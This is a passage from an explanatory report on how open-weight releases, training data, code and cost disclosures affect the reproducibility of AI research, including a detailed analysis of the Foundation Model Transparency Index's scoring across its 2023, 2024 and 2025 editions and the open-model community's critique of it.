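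The developer may also have tested more than the model. Michaelov and colleagues note that a commercial product can combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. In one experiment they cite, a system did better at arithmetic with a calculator. Someone who downloads only the weights of such a system should expect a lower score, but the developer's claim could still be true of the product. A closed developer that published its code and prompts would let outsiders repeat the test through the API, even without the weights, for as long as the model remained available.

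### Checking that a score means anything

A result can be repeatable and still misleading. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked whether numbers were prime, and performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Narayanan and Kapoor found that every number in the test was prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime", or none by always answering "not prime", without being able to tell the difference. The models' tendency to give one answer or the other had changed, but the test could not show whether their ability to identify primes had also changed.

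Narayanan and Kapoor needed only the questions and answers to find this flaw. Train-test overlap is harder to detect. If test questions appeared in the training data, a model may have memorized the answers, and its score would then overstate how well it handles new questions. Kapoor and colleagues therefore write that even the "basic validity" of an evaluation depends on some transparency about the data. An outsider with only the weights can look for signs of memorization but cannot search the training text for the questions.

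Developers could more easily measure the overlap themselves and publish the figure than release the data, and the figure is all that the 2025 index requires. Readers would have to trust the measurement, but they would know more than they do now, since none of the 13 companies in the index disclosed the overlap.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that researchers need the training data as well as the weights to study how biases spread from the data into a model and whether the model amplifies them. Suppose a model describes nurses as women in 90% of its stories about them. A researcher with only the weights can measure that rate, but can't tell whether the model copied it from the training text or exaggerated a lower rate, such as 70%. The two cases would call for different remedies.

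### What rebuilding a model costs

Rebuilding is the most demanding test of a developer's account of its model. It shows whether the published method really produces the published result.

Kapoor and colleagues give a computing cost for training the Llama 2 series, though they use it to illustrate how hard it is to enter the market. Meta used 3.3 million processor-hours, which comes to $5.94 million at the February 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour. This excludes the cost of staff and data preparation.

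IBM has published a fuller cost breakdown for Granite 3 8B, a much smaller model than the largest Llama 2. IBM puts the total at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to choose the training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for later training and experiments. The final pre-training run took 832,102 processor-hours, which comes to $1.87 million at IBM's assumed price of $2.25 per hour.

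These figures suggest how much a complete release would save someone rebuilding the model. They could use IBM's settings to skip the trial runs and the processed data to avoid most of the $4 million as well. The total cost would fall from $10 million to between $2 million and $4 million, which is still more than most university groups can afford. The proportions vary between developers. The company Writer told Wan and colleagues that its model cost $7 million to $8 million, including about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development.

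IBM does not release Granite's training data, citing licensing restrictions, but it lists the public datasets it used, says where to find them, and has published a method for recreating its filtered web text. Some datasets that IBM curated remain private. Wan and colleagues still gave IBM the point for replicable data, because their criterion covers only data that outsiders can obtain publicly or from third parties. Their criterion for code likewise accepts code that differs from what the company used internally. An outsider who followed IBM's documents could build a model much like Granite but could not repeat the training exactly.

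Other supporters of open weights make the same concession as Kapoor and colleagues. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) lists scientific reproducibility among the benefits of open weights, because outsiders can check developers' claims about capability and safety. It also acknowledges that weights do not allow "full end-to-end training reproducibility" without the datasets and training code. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, so even a developer with an interest in promoting open models accepts this limit.

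### Fully open models

Developers who release the data, code and checkpoints along with the weights come much closer to meeting all four needs. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early projects, BLOOM and Pythia, and note that such releases are uncommon even among open models.

A project involving more than 1,000 researchers released BLOOM in 2022, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on a French public supercomputer. EleutherAI's Pythia, from 2023, was smaller and more useful for controlled experiments. EleutherAI trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a model learned something during training and whether larger models learned it sooner. The smallest Pythia model has only 70 million parameters, so a university can afford to retrain it.

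Ai2 has applied this approach to more capable models. It released the first OLMo in February 2024 and Olmo 3, in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, in November 2025. For Olmo 3 it published data and checkpoints from successive stages of training, including the later ones that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. Researchers can use it to check directly whether a model has worked something out or copied it, which they can't do with Llama 2.

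CRFM launched its own project, Marin, in May 2025. Marin opens up the research process as well as the finished model. Researchers propose each experiment in public before they run it, others can comment, and anyone can follow the code and results, including the failures. The project released a model with 8 billion parameters at launch and one with 32 billion later that year. Its records cover the kind of trial and error that IBM spent $2 million on and that most developers never publish. A second team can see which settings Marin's researchers rejected and why, so it can avoid paying to repeat their mistakes.

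The fully open models are much smaller than the leading closed ones, which limits the questions researchers can settle with them. Releasing data also carries legal risk. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing what they trained on. Data that has been published may also become unavailable. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which included a large set of pirated books, and in 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the site hosting the Pile to take the books down. The Pythia weights are still easy to download, but anyone who wants to retrain the models on exactly the original data now has to find an unofficial copy.

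## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what it measures and what it found

Researchers who want to repeat an evaluation or search for leaked test questions depend on what the developer publishes besides the weights. Since 2023, researchers at CRFM, Princeton and MIT have measured how much the leading companies disclose. Their results are also relevant to the 2024 documents' claim that developers who release weights tend to be more transparent in general.

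### How the scoring works

The team assesses one flagship model per company and awards one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators the company satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators covered what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 covered the model itself and its release, and 36 covered its use, from acceptable-use policies to government contracts.

Two team members score every indicator independently. In 2025, that meant 1,300 decisions across 13 companies. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, compared with about 85% in earlier editions, and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft score and could contest it or disclose more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

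Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of what they disclose. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first edition, gives the example of a company that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour. It would earn the point for wages, while a company that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. Similarly, to earn the 2025 point for specialized research access, a company must disclose whether it offers such access and roughly how many academics, companies, nonprofits and governments have it. A company that gave hundreds of researchers access without disclosing this would not earn the point.

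### Three editions, three methods

The mean score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The team changed its method with each new edition, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in transparency.

The team searched for public information on its own in 2023, but in 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, calculate that these new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score. The 2024 edition scored only the companies that agreed to take part, 14 of the 19 the team approached. Two companies from the first edition, Cohere and Inflection, declined.

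For 2025 the team rewrote the indicators. It added 55, kept only 9 unchanged, and made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. Many became stricter. Companies also cooperated less, and only 7 of the 23 the team approached filed reports. The team compiled reports for six others from public sources. These averaged 25 points, against 54 for the companies that wrote their own. Part of that difference comes from the method, because only a company can reveal its own unpublished facts. Companies that decline to file may also be more secretive to begin with.

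Following the six companies that appear in all three editions at least removes the effect of a changing list.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mean | 36 | 54 | 43 |

For these six companies, the fall from 2024 to 2025 is 11 points, not 17, and Meta and OpenAI account for two-thirds of it. The stricter indicators explain some of the decline, but companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

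### What researchers can use

Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with research, but the following eight from the 2025 edition concern access or help outsiders check a developer's results.

| What the company provides or discloses | Companies out of 13 | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 5 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta |
| A program of free API credits for researchers | 5 | Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Writer |
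| Whether it offers specialized access, and to how many | 2 | Amazon, IBM |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 | IBM |
| Reproducible evaluations of capabilities | 2 | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Reproducible evaluations of risks | 1 | IBM |
| Reproducible evaluations of safety measures | 0 | |
| Train-test overlap | 0 | |

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results for their models, but only two met the new standard for reproducibility. Four companies published risk evaluations when they released their models, and only IBM's were reproducible. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, while a report on its risks could invite lawsuits. Neither motive gives a company much reason to help outsiders check its results.

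Eight companies scored zero on the five indicators about the properties of their training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for stating how much data they used.

Eight of the index's indicators can be added up to give a rough research score. They cover weights, code, three kinds of reproducible evaluation, train-test overlap, whether any third party has access to the data, and whether outsiders could replicate the data. IBM earns six of the eight points, AI21 Labs two, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta one each. Writer earns at most one, and the other seven closed developers earn none. This selection of indicators does not come from the index, and another choice would change the numbers a little. The five open developers are ahead on this count, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are ahead only because they released weights.

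### Whether open developers are more transparent

The February 2024 paper and the March comment both cited the 2023 index as evidence that open developers are more transparent. The three open developers in that edition, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, averaged 51 points, against 31 for the seven closed developers. They led on 9 of the index's 13 major dimensions. About 14 points of the 20-point gap came from the indicators on data, labor and computing power, where open developers earned 53% of the points and closed ones 9%. Open developers also led slightly on the indicators about how people use their models, 49% to 43%. Bommasani and colleagues had expected closed developers to be better placed here, because they can observe use through their APIs, but those developers published little of what they saw.

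By May 2024 the lead had shrunk to 5.5 points between the median open developer and the median closed one, and the two were level on the indicators about use. Closed developers disclosed more about risks, safety measures and how they enforce their policies. Adept, a startup that had released its model's weights, scored lowest that year, so Wan and colleagues are mistaken when they write that a closed developer came last in all three editions.

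The 2025 results depend on how one averages them.

| | Open developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |
| Mean | 50 | 35 |
| Median | 32 | 37 |
| Mean without the top scorer | 39 | 30 |

The 2025 paper is inconsistent about some of these figures. It gives the average for IBM and AI21 Labs as 81 in one place and 82.5 in another, and the average for the other three open developers as 30 and then 25.3. It also gives two different scores for Anthropic and for Meta. The individual scores in the table reproduce the paper's overall mean of 40.69 and support the averages of 81 and 30.

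Open developers lead closed ones by 15 points on the mean but trail by 5 on the median, because IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open developers' mean. Some of the 15-point lead is also automatic, since releasing the weights is itself an indicator and earns every open developer a point. Anyone who downloads a model can also work out its size and architecture, so the developer has little reason to keep them secret. On the four indicators covering such basic information, open developers earned 80% of the points and closed ones 12.5%. These four indicators and the one for releasing weights account for nearly 4 of the 15 points.

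A company's customers seem to matter more to its transparency score than its release policy. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The other nine averaged 29, with the three open developers at 30 and the six closed ones at 28. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risk, and so wants to know about its training data and evaluations.

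Several companies changed their release policy between 2024 and 2025, and their scores give a rough test, with mixed results, of whether releasing weights goes with greater disclosure. IBM's flagship model was closed in 2024 and open in 2025, and its score rose from 64 to 95. Mistral switched from open to closed, and its score fell from 55 to 18. But AI21 Labs scored 75 with a closed model and lost 9 points after switching to an open one. Meta released its weights in both years, and its score still fell by almost half.

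Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, concludes, "Openness correlates with—but isn't sufficient for—transparency." The claim that openness isn't sufficient is well supported. The correlation is less certain because in 2025 it rests on two of five open developers, both of which also sell mainly to businesses.

### The objection from open-model researchers

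Days after the first edition appeared, four researchers from the open-model community criticized it in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product and gave little credit for the openness that science needs. They had a stake in the scores, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, or belonged to institutions involved in it. The index had given BLOOM-Z 53 points, and they rescored it at 85.

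Their post, which EleutherAI also published on its blog, compares BLOOM-Z with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 48, only 5 points less than BLOOM-Z. OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method, while BLOOM-Z's makers had published papers, data documentation and weights. The critics thought an index designed for researchers would have given GPT-4 zero. That goes too far, because OpenAI did run a program for outside researchers, with published criteria and a stated waiting time. But a 5-point difference is hard to defend as a measure of how much a scientist could learn about the two models.

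In a private reply that the post quotes in part, the index team told the critics that developers who release weights can earn points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights were not released, had earned five of the six. By their count, weights were worth one point and training data two, so the two most important things for reproducing research made up 3% of the score.

The critics also identified more than ten indicators that made no sense for models that people download and run themselves. Hugging Face lost points for not reporting how many people BLOOM-Z affected, which it had no way of knowing. The index team answered that a developer could earn the points on user data by stating that it did not store or sell any. The critics thought it unfair to penalize researchers for failing to deny something that nobody suspected them of doing.

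The critics' warning that a project which put research openness first could score as low as 30 looks too pessimistic in hindsight. In May 2024, on the same 100 indicators, StarCoder scored highest, with 85. The model came from BigCode, an open scientific collaboration, and its backers, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. StarCoder earned all 32 points for disclosing what went into it, including access to the data. The developers had by then written their own report, so they could address every indicator explicitly. This suggests that the original scoring penalized open projects partly for lacking the right documentation, which the critics had also complained about.

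The critics also worried that companies would hire people to write documents that satisfied the indicators without telling anyone anything useful. Bommasani and colleagues accept that companies could game the scores, and they advise using the index alongside other measures. They also write that transparency "is not an end in itself". The 2024 edition reports that several companies asked to have some indicators marked "not applicable", which the yes-or-no scoring did not allow.

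The 2025 edition addressed some of the objections. The team added the indicator for train-test overlap and set a clear standard for reproducible evaluations. A company that rents its computing power can now earn the point for energy use by naming the provider that withholds the figure. Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was among the outside reviewers of the new indicators. Two other critics, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, had already co-written the February 2024 paper, which relied on the index, with the index's authors.

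The weighting has changed less. Releasing weights still earns one point directly, and the eight research items in the rough score above make up 8% of the total. Writer, which did not release its weights, outscored every open developer except IBM. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples the index team supplied, so having staff who can fill in the form carefully clearly helps. But IBM also published training code and a full cost breakdown, which are useful to researchers whatever its motive. CRFM and Stanford HAI have partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the scores.

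The team avoided the difficulty over research projects like BLOOM-Z by including only companies in the 2025 edition, on the grounds that nonprofit and academic developers work differently. That is reasonable for an index of corporate behavior, but it excludes Ai2, EleutherAI and CRFM's own Marin project, which release far more of what researchers need than most of the companies in the index. Anyone who generalized from the 2025 scores to all open models would underestimate what the most open developers provide.

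In July 2026, the December 2025 edition was still the latest listed on CRFM's website. Its scores describe models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Llama 4. Wan and colleagues expected companies to disclose more about their training data in the next edition, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data and penalties for noncompliance began in August 2026.
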